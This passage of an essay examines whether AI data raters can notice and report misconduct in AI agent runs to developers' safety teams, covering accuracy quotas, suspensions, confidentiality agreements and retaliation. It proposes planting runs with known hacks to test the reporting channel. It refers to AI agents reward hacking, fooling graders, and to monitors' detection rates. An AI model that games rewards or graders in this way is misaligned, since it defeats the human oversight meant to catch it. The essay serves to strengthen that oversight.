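Raters usually have to maintain a quality score, and a badly chosen score can discourage them from flagging rare problems. A GlobalLogic worker told the union that raters had to be 97% accurate, using guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. That target was for AI responses. If it were applied to agent runs and 1% of the runs were bad, a rater who approved everything without reading would meet it with 99% accuracy. METR's best monitor, which has an 87% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would miss the target with 94.9% accuracy.

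The problem is worse if the answer key comes from other raters, because a rater who spots a hack that most others miss gets a lower accuracy score. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described a similar case, in which a reviewer without that expertise marked down a correct response. Managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. A company could reduce this problem by scoring detection and false alarms separately, on runs where it knows the answer from a source other than raters' votes.

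Raters who lose points can also lose work. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended (the text also says "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those weren't paid during the suspension. Only 14% found the rules for staying in good standing completely clear. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager intervened, and the worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only cause. Raters who risk suspension may reasonably decide not to question a run that the system has already marked as a success.

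The survey's respondents came through social media and worker networks, so it probably overrepresents people with complaints. It also had no questions about reports of model misbehavior. It can show that many raters have reasons to be cautious, but not how often they keep quiet about something they have seen.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality agreements mainly restrict what raters can tell outsiders. A former data worker told AFP (2025) that such an agreement prevented her from naming one of her employers. The OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox weren't allowed to talk to the press. Such an agreement needn't stop a rater from reporting a finding to the client's safety staff. Nobody seems to have published enough of these contracts to show whether they allow this or require every complaint to go through the vendor. A rater who has signed only a broad promise of secrecy may not want to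 risk breaking it by contacting the client.

People fear the kind of consequences that followed the best-documented recent leak. In February 2026, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate recordings. A worker at Sama in Nairobi, whom Arends calls Grace, said that managers then searched for the source and threatened to "deal with" them. Meta's task queues were empty by midnight. In April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. Grace said workers had heard that the article was the reason, but neither company answered Arends's questions, so the connection rests on the workers' account.

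That case concerned users' privacy, and the information went to journalists. Raters have also faced retaliation over working conditions. AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* quotes a researcher who sees the dismissal and later reinstatement of raters at Appen, another vendor, as part of a wider pattern in the industry. A rater who reports a reward hack through the proper channel poses much less of a threat to an employer, and might be thanked for it. But raters have seen what happened to others, and they can't be sure they will be treated differently.

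### Reports that reach someone

There is no well-known public case in which a contractor reported misconduct in an agent run and the report reached a developer's safety team. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because the developer would have little reason to publicize a report it handled well, and the contractor's agreement would probably forbid the contractor from disclosing it.

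AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI, found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people inside AI companies raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It is unclear how many of them, if any, were raters. OpenAI has compared its monitor's alerts with interactions that employees reported separately, so its staff, at least, can report interactions and have someone check the reports. It isn't public whether contractors can do the same.

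Sometimes contractors' findings about AI errors do reach the client but change very little. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told the union that writers spend about a quarter of their day responding to complaints about quality. The client wants proof that its AI tool, not the writers, introduced an error, so the writers search each document's version history. This is much like reading an action log to establish who did what. Afterward, they still have to fix every error themselves.

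Raters had a better role in MALT, where METR used contractors to help confirm the labels. The people who needed to know about misconduct had asked the contractors about it. A suspicious run counted as a result, so they didn't have to fit it into a form designed for something else. These reviewers are not typical, though, because other methods had already picked out many of the runs they read.

### The case for narrow tasks

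Vendors have good reasons to give raters one question about one piece of work. People agree more when they have a specific criterion, as the annotators of LPS-Bench did, than when they judge something like persuasion between agents. Developers also protect the ratings from bias by withholding their names, since raters might favor a company they like or whose contract they hope to keep.

Secrecy protects sensitive information. Mercor said in 2026 that it had been hacked, and Futurism reported that the data allegedly stolen included Slack data and videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to workers. Meta paused its projects with the company. A year earlier, Scale AI had left confidential training files for Meta, Google and xAI in open Google Docs, some of which anyone could edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Agent runs may be even more sensitive, because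 they can contain source code and passwords, and a collection of successful reward hacks would show people how to fool the developer's graders. Letting each rater browse hundreds of related runs would make any future leak worse.

Some raters are unreliable. Vendors have fired contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, for having AI do their work. Fixed questions with known answers make it easier to catch these contractors and any who choose bad answers on purpose. An open invitation to report anything strange could attract plausible AI-written reports that waste investigators' time.

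Even honest raters would produce many false reports. Suppose that 1,000 raters each read 20 runs a week, that one run in 1,000 contains misconduct, and that raters report half of the bad runs and 2% of the good ones. Safety staff would get about 410 reports a week, of which ten would be real. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 137 hours, or three to four full-time jobs. A large developer could afford that, but the staff would have to keep taking reports seriously when 40 in a row might be wrong.

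These arguments are strong reasons to keep the main task narrow, but raters should still have a way to report other things they notice. A form could end with an optional question about anything the task didn't ask for, and require raters who answer it to cite a line in the log. Another reader could check that line before the report went to the developer's safety staff. These reports would have to stay out of the rater's accuracy score, and those based on the model's reasoning would also have to stay out of its reward.

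A company could test the route from raters to its safety team with little effort by planting a few runs with known hacks in tasks that ask about something else, such as code style. It could then count how many raters mention the hack and how many of those reports reach the safety team. If raters noticed the hacks but the team never heard about them, giving raters more time or better displays wouldn't fix the problem. No developer or vendor seems to have published such a count.
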